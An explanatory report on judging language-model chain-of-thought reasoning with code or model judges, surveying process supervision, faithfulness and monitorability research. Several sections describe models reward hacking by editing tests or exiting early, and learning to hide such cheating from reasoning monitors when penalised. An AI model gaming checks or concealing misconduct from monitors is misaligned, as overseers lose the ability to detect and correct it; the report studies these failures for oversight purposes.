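# Judging chain-of-thought reasoning with rules or with language models, under human oversight

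## What it means to judge a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used the term for a series of steps in ordinary language that lead to the output. They got models to write such steps by placing a few worked examples before each question, and the largest models' success rate on a set of grade-school word problems more than doubled. Today's reasoning models write long chains without examples because their developers have trained them to.

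Much of that training is reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the policy, attempts a problem many times. Each attempt receives a number, the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. The reward can be very simple. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the one used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It is the sum of two equally weighted parts: an accuracy reward for a correct final answer in a required place, such as a box, and a format reward for putting the reasoning between designated tags. A program computes both parts, and neither depends on the quality of the reasoning between the tags.

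In this report, a judge is anything that assigns a verdict or score to a model's reasoning or answer. Many papers use the term "verifier" or "grader" instead.

### The answer and the steps

Suppose a model is asked how many unbroken pens remain if 12 boxes hold 15 pens each and 20 of the pens are broken. It writes "12 × 15 = 170; 170 − 10 = 160" and answers 160. The answer is right, since 180 − 20 = 160, but both steps contain a mistake. The product is 10 too low, and the model then subtracts 10 instead of 20, so the errors cancel.

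An outcome check covers only the final answer. Used as a reward, it equals 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so the pens solution gets full marks. A judgement of the steps covers what comes before the answer. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) calls training on these two kinds of feedback "outcome supervision" and "process supervision".

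Whether a model is trained on judgments of its steps or only of its final answers affects what it learns. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models on grade-school word problems and asked people to mark the first major mistake in each solution. When training relied on final answers alone, 12.4% of solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step, compared with 3.8% for their best model trained on human-written solutions and human verdicts on steps. The share of wrong final answers differed much less, at 16.6% and 12.9%, so checking only the answers would have missed most of the difference.

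Cases like the pens seem to become more common as problems get harder. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains with right answers from one model on grade-school problems and found two that had reached the answer by coincidence. On much harder problems, human evaluators for *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) found valid reasoning in fewer than half of the solutions with a correct final answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning into types. One is numerical coincidence, which includes the pens solution and reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes. Another is an error that doesn't affect the final answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of x = 5 when the question asks for the absolute value. They then tested leading 2025 models on 32 problems that a small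 model had solved only through bad reasoning. Bad reasoning led to 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The problems were chosen because they had produced this failure before, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they show that the failure still occurs in models stronger than those of 2022.

A flawed chain is therefore poor evidence that the answer is wrong. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) adds that judging a chain usually takes more ability than judging an answer, because the judge has to verify every intermediate step.

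### Two kinds of judge

A rule-based judge computes its verdict with fixed program code, such as a parser, a calculator, a game engine or a proof checker. In the pens example, a short program could find every expression of the form "a × b = c" or "a − b = c" and recompute it. The program would reject "12 × 15 = 170" but accept "170 − 10 = 160", which is correct arithmetic, and so miss the misread 20. To catch that error, it would need a list of the quantities in the question. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) has a language model make such a list from the question alone, before any model translates the reasoning into checkable form. The list is made first because a model that has seen the reasoning may leave out a fact that would expose an error in it.

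*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) writes a language-model judge as a function J(I, R, C) → s, which takes an instruction I, one or more responses R and a context C, and returns a signal s such as a score or a ranking. The judge may be a general model given written instructions or a model trained to score, such as a process reward model, which scores each step. The instructions can address the pens problem directly. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), the prompt tells the judge to mark reasoning as flawed if any step is invalid, even when the final answer is correct, and to name the earliest invalid step.

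Such a judge can compare the 10 with the 20 in the question and may catch both mistakes, but the correct answer may also sway it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested this with pairs of answers to maths and science questions. A language model rewrote the better answer in each pair, turning its reasoning into nonsense but keeping its conclusion, so a sound judge should have switched to the other answer. After a correction for chance, five judges from 2026 failed to switch in 2% to 10% of cases, compared with 35% for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is a large improvement, but the test was easy. One rewritten answer derives a price from the square root of a dragon's scale, whereas an error like 170 in place of 180 is much harder to notice.

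| Judge | "12 × 15 = 170" | "170 − 10 = 160" | Answer 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | no verdict | no verdict | accepts |
| Arithmetic rule | rejects | accepts | no verdict |
| Language-model judge | may reject | may reject | may let it excuse the steps |

A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *PRIME* (2026) includes a solution with a correct result and a faulty derivation. A rule-based verifier correctly rejected the solution, but only because it failed to recognise the correct result. A verifier that considered only the result accepted the solution, and one that read the derivation found the result correct and the derivation faulty.

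The literature uses "rule-based" in two incompatible senses. In *DeepSeek-R1* the rules are code. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) follows that usage and notes that other authors call the same thing "verifiable rewards". OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) instead uses rules written in words. It broke a policy for refusing unsafe requests into short statements, for example that a response contains a brief apology or that it criticises the user's morals. A language model then estimated the probability that each statement was true of a response, and a weighted sum of those estimates went into the reward.

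Here, "rule-based" always means that code computes the verdict, and a "rubric" is a set of criteria in words that a language model applies. This distinction matters because a calculator applies "12 × 15 must equal 180" identically on every machine, whereas the verdict on "the refusal is not judgmental" depends on which model reads it. Mu and colleagues found that their grader's average accuracy against human labels rose from about 44% with their smallest model to about 94% with their largest.

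### Three questions about a step

Judging a chain of thought can mean asking whether a step is correct, whether it is faithful to what the model did, or whether it reveals misconduct. These questions can have different answers for the same step.

Correctness has several parts. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) distinguishes groundedness (the step agrees with the question), validity (it contains no error of inference or calculation), coherence (earlier steps supply what it needs) and utility (it helps to reach the right answer). The step "12 × 15 = 170" is invalid. The 10 in the next step is ungrounded, and arguably incoherent too, since no earlier step introduces a 10. Researchers often estimate utility as the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point, because this needs no human labels. By that measure, the solution gets worse at 170 and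 recovers when the misread 10 brings the total back to 160, so a judge of utility would give the misreading a good mark.

Researchers also have to decide whether a step counts as correct when it relies on an earlier error. Had the model continued with "170 − 20 = 150", the new step would be sound in itself. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) would count it as valid, because it defines a valid step as one that follows from the problem and the preceding steps, assuming those are correct. Uesato and colleagues counted everything from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, so this step would fail. Either convention is workable, but accuracy figures for judges under one do not apply to the other.

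A step is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. (Lee and Hockenmaier warn that many authors use "faithful" for agreement with the question and the earlier steps, which is a form of correctness.) The pens model may have computed 170, in which case its first step is faithful but wrong. Or it may have had 160 available from the start and written the same text, with arithmetic that ends at 160.

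Experiments on a model can provide evidence about its reasoning that a judge that only reads the chain of thought cannot get. Mang and colleagues forbade a model to reason and looked at its 64 most probable answers. For problems on which its written solutions had jumped to the correct result without a derivation, that result was among the 64 in 83% of cases, against 63% for other kinds of false success. They suspect the model had memorised the answers. Wei and colleagues found evidence pointing the other way in an older model. When it wrote its chain after the answer, its accuracy fell to roughly the level without a chain, so the steps had contributed to its answers. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, intervened inside a model that was looking for security flaws in code. When they suppressed an internal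 signal associated with the reasoning step "this code has a vulnerability", the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Suppressing random signals changed 5 to 11. The difference is modest, and Li and colleagues treat it as evidence relevant to faithfulness, but not a full demonstration of it.

The question about misconduct concerns what the model is doing or about to do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends reading chains for "the intent to misbehave", while conceding that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. Suppose the pens solution had opened with "the answer file in the test folder gives 160, so the steps should end there". That sentence would not change any verdict on the arithmetic. Even if the arithmetic were flawless and the solution passed every test of correctness, a supervisor would need to see that sentence more than any other.

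Monitorability is the usual word for how well an observer can tell such things from the reasoning, and it depends on both the observer and the model. Li and colleagues argue that monitorability needs its own evidence. In one of their studies, a monitor correctly identified when a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the result does not show that reading the chain helped.

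### What a verdict is for

A verdict on a chain of thought can be used as a training reward or an evaluation score, or to flag the case for a human to read. An error rate that is acceptable for one of these uses may be far too high for another.

Training is the most demanding use of a judge, because the policy changes in response to the judge's errors. An outcome check that rewards the pens solution reinforces both of the solution's mistakes. If a judge is consistently lenient in some way, the policy can learn to exploit that. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the judge's score rises but the work it is supposed to measure gets no better. DeepSeek's developers chose not to use neural reward models for reasoning tasks for this reason. Small biases also matter, even when they don't change the verdict. Lukassen and colleagues also tested judges that return a probability for each option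 instead of text. For several irrelevant cues, such as an invented citation, the typical judge of this kind shifted its probability by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts without changing its verdict. A tally of verdicts would miss those shifts, but a reward based on the probability would pass them on to the policy.

An evaluation doesn't change the model, so a wrong verdict only distorts the total. The pens solution, for example, would count as one more solved problem. People can re-judge a sample, estimate how often the judge wrongly accepts solutions and how often it wrongly rejects them, and correct the total.

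When a monitor raises an alarm, a person decides what to do about it. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that looks for the concerns a user describes in a prompt, from the leak of one particular email address to privacy leaks in general. False alarms take time to read, but a reader can dismiss them. Missed cases are worse because nobody is alerted to look at them, and in the pens example an outcome check gives no one a reason to open the file.

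### What human oversight consists of

In this report, human oversight of a judge has five parts: people set the standard, can reproduce a verdict, can find the judge's errors, can overrule the judge, and can still read the reasoning as evidence of what the model did. An arrangement may have only some of these parts.

People set the standard for a rule-based judge by writing its code, which covers only what they thought to encode. With a rubric, they write criteria that a model interprets. Mu and colleagues object to broad instructions such as "choose the response that is less harmful", which leave the definition of harm to the model. They wrote narrow statements instead and labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's prompts. Human judges need precise instructions too. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, some annotators preferred replies that gave a US suicide hotline number,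 which would not have helped people elsewhere.

A verdict is easiest to reproduce when it comes from code. A program, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it, "returns the same score every time", and a person can check by hand that 12 × 15 is 180. When Lukassen and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompt twice to five language-model judges, the judges repeated 91 to 98% of their verdicts on general questions and 97% or more on maths and science. But repetition shows only that a judge is stable. Most of the judges in that study that gave probabilities repeated practically every verdict, and all of them were biased.

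In a human audit, people re-judge a sample of cases to find errors. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model had claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program overflow its memory. A jury of three language models, given the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, unanimously accepted the analysis. Human reviewers rejected it because all the functions involved stop at the same null character, so no overflow occurs. Across three tested models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

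Human judgments in an audit also vary. Two people in that study agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). In the experiment by Uesato and colleagues, the share of solutions judged faulty falls from 12.4% to 2.1% if both raters must see an error, and rises to 22.8% if one is enough. A judge's error rate therefore always depends on how particular people read the standard.

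Overruling a judge means replacing its verdict with a person's decision before the verdict takes effect. This is routine for an alarm, and in an evaluation it only requires correcting an entry. In training, the policy may have learned from a bad verdict long before anyone looks at it, so the practical remedy is to change the rule or rubric and train again.

People can use the reasoning as evidence only if they can see it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic lets customers receive the raw chain, a summary or neither, while OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries. An outside auditor who gets a summary cannot tell whether "170" appeared in the original. The chain must also remain informative about the model. OpenAI described process supervision as beneficial because it trains a model to produce reasoning that humans endorse. But humans can endorse reasoning that is not faithful,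 and a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write whatever the judge accepts.

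## Deciding whether to score the reasoning at all

A developer can train a reasoning model on its final answers alone, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, or let the reasoning affect the reward too. The case for scoring the reasoning is that a reward for right answers does little to keep the steps sound, or even relevant. But the chain of thought is also evidence about the model, and a reward that depends on the text can make that evidence less reliable. Experiments support both arguments, but mostly on different kinds of text, so the decision depends largely on which kind the developer would score.

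### What training on answers alone leaves behind

Uesato and colleagues found that models trained only on outcomes can reach right answers through wrong steps. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, built two measures to look for another defect, answers that don't depend on the written steps at all.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) tests whether the model uses its own text. Yu and colleagues cut a chain after its first k tokens (words or word fragments), make the model answer at once, and record p_k, the probability of the answer that it gave after the full chain. They compare this with p_T, the probability of the same answer once all T tokens are there. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The score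 is the average over all the cuts:

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), for k from 1 to T

If the pens model gives 160 a probability of 90% both before it writes anything and at the end, its CIR is close to zero and the steps had little effect on the answer. CIR is high if 160 becomes likely only after the last subtraction.

Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) tests whether another reader could use the chain of thought. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the chain, then give the chain to a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. A chain can pass with steps missing, and it can also pass when it is wrong, because the test compares the two answers only with each other.

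The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises. A program scored each answer, and nothing scored the reasoning. Accuracy generally rose, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, the final CIR was below 0.1. On one task that asks for a series of operations on a matrix, the model became more accurate while its chains shrank to vague plans that never showed the matrix between operations.

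Yu and colleagues suspected that the model didn't need to reason in writing on such tasks, so they trained it again with instructions to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the version that wrote reasoning was on average 5 percentage points less accurate than the version that wrote none. On the other tasks it was 18 points more accurate. The written reasoning therefore deteriorated under outcome-only training mainly on tasks where the model didn't need it, and on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, CIR and SR reliably rose as well. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* also reports that training on checkable answers can make chains more informative early on, though the effect depends heavily on how diverse the training data are and whether they include instruction-following. But a person reading a fluent chain can't tell which kind of task it came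 from.

Yu and colleagues found two ways to raise the scores. On eight tasks with scores near zero, they first trained the model to imitate reasoning from a stronger model, o3-mini, and then ran the outcome-only training. Imitating 64 examples raised the final CIR from 0.05 to about 0.4 and the final SR from less than 0.1 to about 0.65. Adding either CIR or SR to the reward also tended to raise both scores, and it left accuracy about the same. Because a model could cheat on SR by copying the question into the chain, they also computed a stricter version that deletes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained.

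The experiment used small models on puzzles, and larger models on harder work may depend more on the reasoning they write. Still, it is good evidence that rewarding right answers does not reliably keep the reasoning informative. It is weaker evidence for using a judge to score the reasoning, because imitation needs no judge and neither CIR nor SR requires anyone to decide whether a step is good. CIR is computed from the model's own probabilities, and SR measures only whether a reader can follow the chain to an answer.

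### How a penalty can change the words and leave the conduct

Suppose a model is working on a harder problem than the one about the pens. It solves this problem honestly three times in ten, and the answer is in a test folder. A correct answer earns 1 point. A monitor reads the chain of thought and subtracts 1 point if the model admits there to using the folder.

| What the model does | Average reward without the monitor | Average reward with the monitor |
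|---|---|---|
| Uses the folder and writes that it does | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the folder and doesn't write it | 1 | 1 |
| Works honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The developer wants the penalty to move the model from the first row to the third, but the second row earns a higher reward. Nothing in the reward discourages the model from avoiding the penalty this way, because the monitor sees only the text, and the text is clean.

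Training may not reach the second row immediately. In a chain of thought, a plan usually comes before the act and makes it more likely. For example, skipping tests is a natural continuation of "let me try to skip some of the unit tests". So at first, discouraging the sentence also discourages the act, and honest attempts become more common. But the model samples many attempts per problem, and eventually some of them use the folder without saying so, get the full reward, and become more common.

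How soon this happens should depend on how much the model needs to write out its reasoning to take the shortcut. A model can change one line of a test file without planning it in writing, but it may be unable to carry out a twenty-step exploit unless it writes out the plan.

The same argument gives some reason to expect candid reasoning when nobody penalises the text. OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives two reasons. Training that never penalises the reasoning gives the model no incentive to disguise it. Training also favours the chains that most help the model reach a rewarded answer, so their content should be relevant to what the model does. Both reasons concern incentives, and the second fails when the model can find the answer without the chain, as Yu and colleagues' puzzles show.

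### OpenAI's experiment of 2025

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested the effect at OpenAI in 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They first used a monitor only to detect misbehavior, not to train the model. A frontier model had found two ways to pass coding tests without doing the work, including exiting the program before all the tests had run. GPT-4o caught 95% of these cases when given the model's reasoning along with its actions, and 60% when given the actions alone. A developer could lose that advantage by making the reasoning unreliable.

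Next they put a monitor into the reward of a less advanced model. The model had to make failing tests pass and could edit the tests, though its instructions forbade this. A program detected cheating by undoing the edits and rerunning the tests. Without a penalty on the reasoning, the model cheated more as training went on, and it wrote about cheating so openly that the monitor eventually caught almost every case. With the penalty, the model cheated less and produced more honest solutions. However, it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall (the share of cheating attempts it flagged) fell to nearly zero. In a typical chain, the penalized model considers several plausible repairs, lists the files to check, and then alters a test so that it passes trivially.

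Early in the run, the penalised model solved more problems honestly than the other model and cheated no more often, so a developer who stopped there would have benefited from the penalty. But it is hard to know when to stop. Baker and colleagues could see when the penalty stopped helping because they had planted a form of cheating that a program could detect. In ordinary training, a developer who sees fewer alarms can't tell from that whether the model is cheating less or just admitting it less.

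Baker and colleagues note that hacks this simple got past the monitor only because it had access to the reasoning and not the actions. The result therefore shows that the reasoning stopped contributing to detection, not that a penalised model escapes all detection.

The experiment complicated OpenAI's 2023 case for process supervision because, as Baker and colleagues point out, including a monitor's score in the reward is a form of process supervision. The two results are compatible because the 2023 judges penalized mathematical mistakes, while the 2025 judge penalized signs of an intention to cheat.

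A few months later, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and many others from across the field, called the opportunity to read models' reasoning "fragile". It recommended that developers of frontier models consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Under this recommendation, a developer could still score some reasoning if the reason for doing so outweighed any loss of monitorability.

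### An accidental penalty at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) provides more recent evidence from a small training run that was not part of any production model (section 3.4.5.2). Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's analysts then went back to the run to see what the penalty had done.

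*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes figures for how a model changed over the course of training. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

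If the run started with 100 hacks, about 11 would be silent and 89 open. If the number of hacks then grew by 26%, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by only about a tenth. These counts are rough, because the 26% refers to features associated with hacking. Anyone who tracked the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a 61% fall and concluded that the problem was going away.

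Google also had a comparable run from after it had removed the reasoning from the reward's input, and in that run the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison is evidence that the change in wording came from the penalty rather than from something else about long training that made the model terser. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, and in OpenAI's experiment cheating rose during training without any penalty on the reasoning.

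Both companies saw the same effect, but it was weaker in Google's run. OpenAI's monitor ended up missing nearly all the hacks, whereas Google's model was still disclosing almost two thirds of its hacks at the end. One small run can't show whether the model would have stopped disclosing those too with more training. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

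Anthropic has also disclosed that in some of its training episodes, the scoring had access to the model's reasoning. Access alone does not prove that the reasoning changed. That depends on whether, and how often, the scores varied with its content. But together with Google's accident, the disclosure shows that a developer can unintentionally break a policy of not scoring the reasoning, because the policy also depends on what the training system passes to the scorer.

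### Whether the kind of judge matters

Scoring the chain with code can do the same damage as scoring it with a language model, as OpenAI's monitor did with GPT-4o. A three-line program that deducts a point whenever the chain contains "hack" or "skip the test" also rewards the model for not mentioning that it is cheating, and it is easier to evade because the model can use a synonym.

The more important question is whether the judged text is the thing the developer cares about or only a report of it. The equation "12 × 15 = 180" is part of the work, so a judge that rewards it for being correct is assessing the work directly, and a model can't make the equation right by describing it differently. The pens model's sentence about the answer file is a report of something the model does elsewhere, such as opening a file or editing a test, and the model can stop reporting it while continuing to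 do it.

Rewarding correct arithmetic can also make the chain of thought less informative. A model can satisfy an arithmetic rule by writing no equations or by adding easy ones, which is ordinary reward hacking. Or it may write correct steps that have nothing to do with how it found the answer. But neither behavior selectively removes the sentences a supervisor most needs.

Code still has an advantage over a language model as a judge. A program that extracts equations and recomputes them ignores the sentence about the answer file, and anyone who reads the program can confirm this. A language-model judge reads the whole chain, and if its rubric asks whether every step follows from the problem, it may well mark that sentence as an invalid step, correctly by that standard. The reward then penalises admissions, even though nobody wrote that penalty into the rubric. A developer can check for this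 before training by adding an admission to some otherwise unchanged chains and seeing whether the scores change. This test is hardly necessary for code, and for a language model it covers only the admissions that someone thought to try.

### Rewarding informative reasoning without a monitor

Reasoning may not stay informative even when it is left unscored, which makes leaving it alone harder to recommend. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found this in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They trained small Qwen models in three settings, each with a shortcut that a flawed outcome check would accept. In the coding setting, a solution had to pass only two tests, which the model could see, so it could write code for just those two cases. In the mathematics setting, the check accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. In the third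 setting, the model translated mathematical statements into the language of the proof checker Lean, and the result only had to compile, so a statement with no content could pass.

In the mathematics and Lean settings, a monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even though the reward did not depend on the reasoning. The chains of thought looked like real attempts, with correct intermediate steps, but the output then exploited the flaw. Adding a monitor to the reward made matters worse in all three settings. In the coding setting, the model hacked less for about 400 training steps, then went back to hacking with reasoning that fooled the monitor. OpenAI's experiment followed the same sequence.

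Anwar and colleagues argue that developers can train for monitorability directly. Call the prompt X, the chain of thought Z, the output O, and the property to be monitored Y, for example whether the output uses a shortcut. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one thing tells you about another. Let δ be the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the chain as well as the prompt. Then

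0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

If I(Y; Z | X), the information the chain carries about the shortcut beyond what the prompt reveals, is 0.02 nats, even a perfect monitor gains at most 20 percentage points from reading the chain. Training on this quantity would need labels showing which outputs use shortcuts. Anwar and colleagues therefore reward I(O; Z | X), the information the chain carries about the whole output, which needs neither labels nor a monitor.

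They estimate it from a group of 16 attempts at the same prompt. For each attempt, they divide the probability of its output given its own chain by the average probability of that output given each of the 16 chains. The logarithm of this ratio, adjusted for the output's length and capped, goes into the reward. The reward is highest when only the output's own chain makes it likely. If all 16 chains lead equally well to the same output, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero, so copying a common answer into the chain adds no reward.

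With this term added, and the monitor still in the reward, the monitor's accuracy stayed high on coding and mathematics. Hacking died out in the first and never took hold in the second. In the Lean setting it became less common but did not stop. A language-model judge also rated the final chains from 0 to 4 for coverage, meaning how completely they lay out what leads to the answer:

| Reward | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
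|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The middle row shows that training against the monitor in coding and mathematics raised the coverage rating but lowered the monitor's accuracy, so chains can look more complete as they become more misleading. The same judge rated legibility at 3.9 or higher in every cell, so readers who checked only whether the reasoning was clear and detailed would have noticed nothing wrong.

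Anwar and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the theory. Information about the output divides into information about the shortcut and information about everything else, and a model can earn the reward with the second alone. To try to provoke gaming, they also trained a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on science questions and told it in the prompt that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. They conclude that current models don't seriously game the reward, because explicit attempts to exploit the grader stayed at about 1% and the estimated information rose only modestly. Still, the jump in repeated answers suggests some caution about models that work out the grading scheme for themselves.

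In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (December 2026), Bakker and Anwar proposed using the objective in a separate final stage of training. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor: one from training to write shorter chains, one from training against a monitor, and one from further training on synthetic documents. The extra stage improved monitorability in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not become harder to monitor.

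This is the best answer so far to the claim that any pressure on the reasoning is harmful. The direction of the pressure matters, and rewarding a model for saying more about the output doesn't reward it for saying less about misconduct. It does make oversight somewhat harder, because people can't recompute a ratio of model probabilities by hand or dispute it as they could a verdict on a step. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the reasoning is correct, so a developer who wants better arithmetic from the pens model still needs a judge to check the arithmetic.

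### Decline from other causes

Monitorability also depends on decisions unrelated to judges. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes frontier models as generally but not perfectly monitorable, and finds that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. Anything that lets a model do the same work with less written reasoning could therefore make it harder to monitor.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looked at two indirect signs of how hard a model is to monitor through its reasoning. The first is how much the model can do without written reasoning, and the second is controllability, or how well it can shape its reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding a certain word. A model that can do a lot without written reasoning can misbehave without writing anything down, and one with high controllability may be able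 to write reasoning that leaves the misbehavior out. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had found controllability low across frontier reasoning models and treated this as reassuring, but the November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can raise it. The November study also found that base models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, can do more without written reasoning, as can models with certain changes of architecture. OpenAI's researchers call both signs imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

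Others see the same trend. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence from more than one company that lower perplexity tends to go with greater ability to work without a chain. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models, some faster than the institute expected. Controllability also wasn't low everywhere to begin with. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on OpenAI's test than all current models, which nobody knew when it came out because the test didn't exist yet.

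The reasoning will become less useful whatever developers do, but it seems premature to stop protecting it. The decline reduces the long-run benefit of leaving the text alone. However, the mechanism behind the OpenAI and Google results requires a model that can act without writing about it, and as models get better at this, a penalty should make them stop writing about the act sooner. The same penalty is therefore riskier on a model of late 2026 than it was on the one that Baker and colleagues trained. The trend does undermine any plan in which unscored reasoning is the only safeguard.

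### Ways to limit the pressure

The most cautious course is to hide the reasoning from the judge and give the reward code only the final answer. Google's comparison run suggests that this removes the direct pressure on the reasoning. However, the developer can no longer use the reward to correct bad steps, and some chains will drift away from the answers, as they did in Yu and colleagues' puzzles. A monitor can still read the reasoning to alert people, or to discard suspect answers when the model is in use. Baker and colleagues simulated discarding answers by giving the model up to 32 attempts at each problem, stopping when the monitor accepted one. With the model that had never been penalised, the accepted solutions seldom involved cheating, but midway through training the monitor often rejected all 32 attempts, which left many problems unsolved.

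Hiding the reasoning from the grader does not remove every influence on it. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to comply with a usage policy may change the reasoning too. A length penalty may push the model to do more of its work outside the written reasoning. If engineers fix only the flaws that a monitor flags, training can still reward exploits that the reasoning doesn't mention. Baker and colleagues list all of these as possible pressures but had not measured their size. Accidental exposure is easier to rule out, because a developer can blank out the reasoning in a sample of attempts and confirm that no reward changes.

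A second possibility is to score a separate explanation. The model reasons freely, then writes a solution for the reader, and only the solution goes to the judge. For the pens, the explanation would read "12 × 15 = 180 and 180 − 20 = 160", which a program or a language model could mark. This suits a developer who wants correct and readable solutions, and it removes one common motive for tidying up the reasoning, which is to make it fit to show to users. Baker and colleagues suggest having another model write a summary for that purpose, and they leave open whether process supervision could apply to only part of a chain. But an explanation written for a judge is poor evidence of how the model got its answer, and it could be perfect even if the private reasoning mentions the answer file. People therefore need to keep both texts, and a conflict between them is a good reason to review the case.

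The third option is to score steps only on tasks where misconduct is not a concern. If the model has no files to open and no tests to edit, its reasoning will contain little misconduct to reveal, so there is little risk in scoring its arithmetic. The subject alone doesn't settle whether a task qualifies. Anwar and colleagues' mathematics problems looked harmless, but the check would accept any negative number. The whole process for rewarding answers has to be sound, and developers often discover its flaws by reading the reasoning. It therefore makes sense to run a task for a while with the reasoning unscored, and to begin scoring steps once that has turned up no flaws. Even then, writing habits that a model learns on the scored tasks might carry over to tasks where it has misconduct to hide. A developer can check for this as Baker and colleagues did, by giving the trained model a task with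 a known shortcut and seeing whether its reasoning still mentions taking the shortcut.

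## Writing a rule-based judge of reasoning steps

A program can recompute "12 × 15" only if it can find the equation in the text, and it can reject 170 only if it has a way to get 180. Most of the work in writing a rule-based judge of steps therefore goes into getting the model to state its claims in predictable places, and into finding something to check each claim against. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, describe a complete procedure, which they call verifiable process supervision (VPS), and test it on chess and grade-school mathematics. (*GRPO-VPS*, a different method with a similar name, probes how strongly the model believes in the correct answer as its reasoning proceeds.)

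### From free text to checkable claims

The procedure starts with a schema, which specifies the claims the model should make, their order and their wording. In the chess schema, the model lists several candidate moves. For each one, it reports whether the move captures a piece, gives check or forces mate, how play might continue, how large the advantage is in pawns, and how likely the player is to win. It then gives the best move. A typical line is "Black's win rate is about 87.03%", from which a short search pattern can extract the number.

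Next, the model has to learn the schema. Kim and colleagues built 10,000 example traces from positions that Stockfish, a strong chess engine, had already analysed, and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. This stage mainly teaches the format. Afterwards the model wrote tidy analyses but picked the best move in only about a fifth of the test positions.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The model analyses a new position, a parser extracts its claims, and a checker compares each claim with a ground truth. The rules of chess settle whether a move captures a piece or gives check. For win rates and continuations, the ground truth is Stockfish's own estimate. Stockfish measures an advantage in hundredths of a pawn (cp), and a formula from the chess site Lichess turns this into a win rate:

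win rate = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × cp)) − 1)

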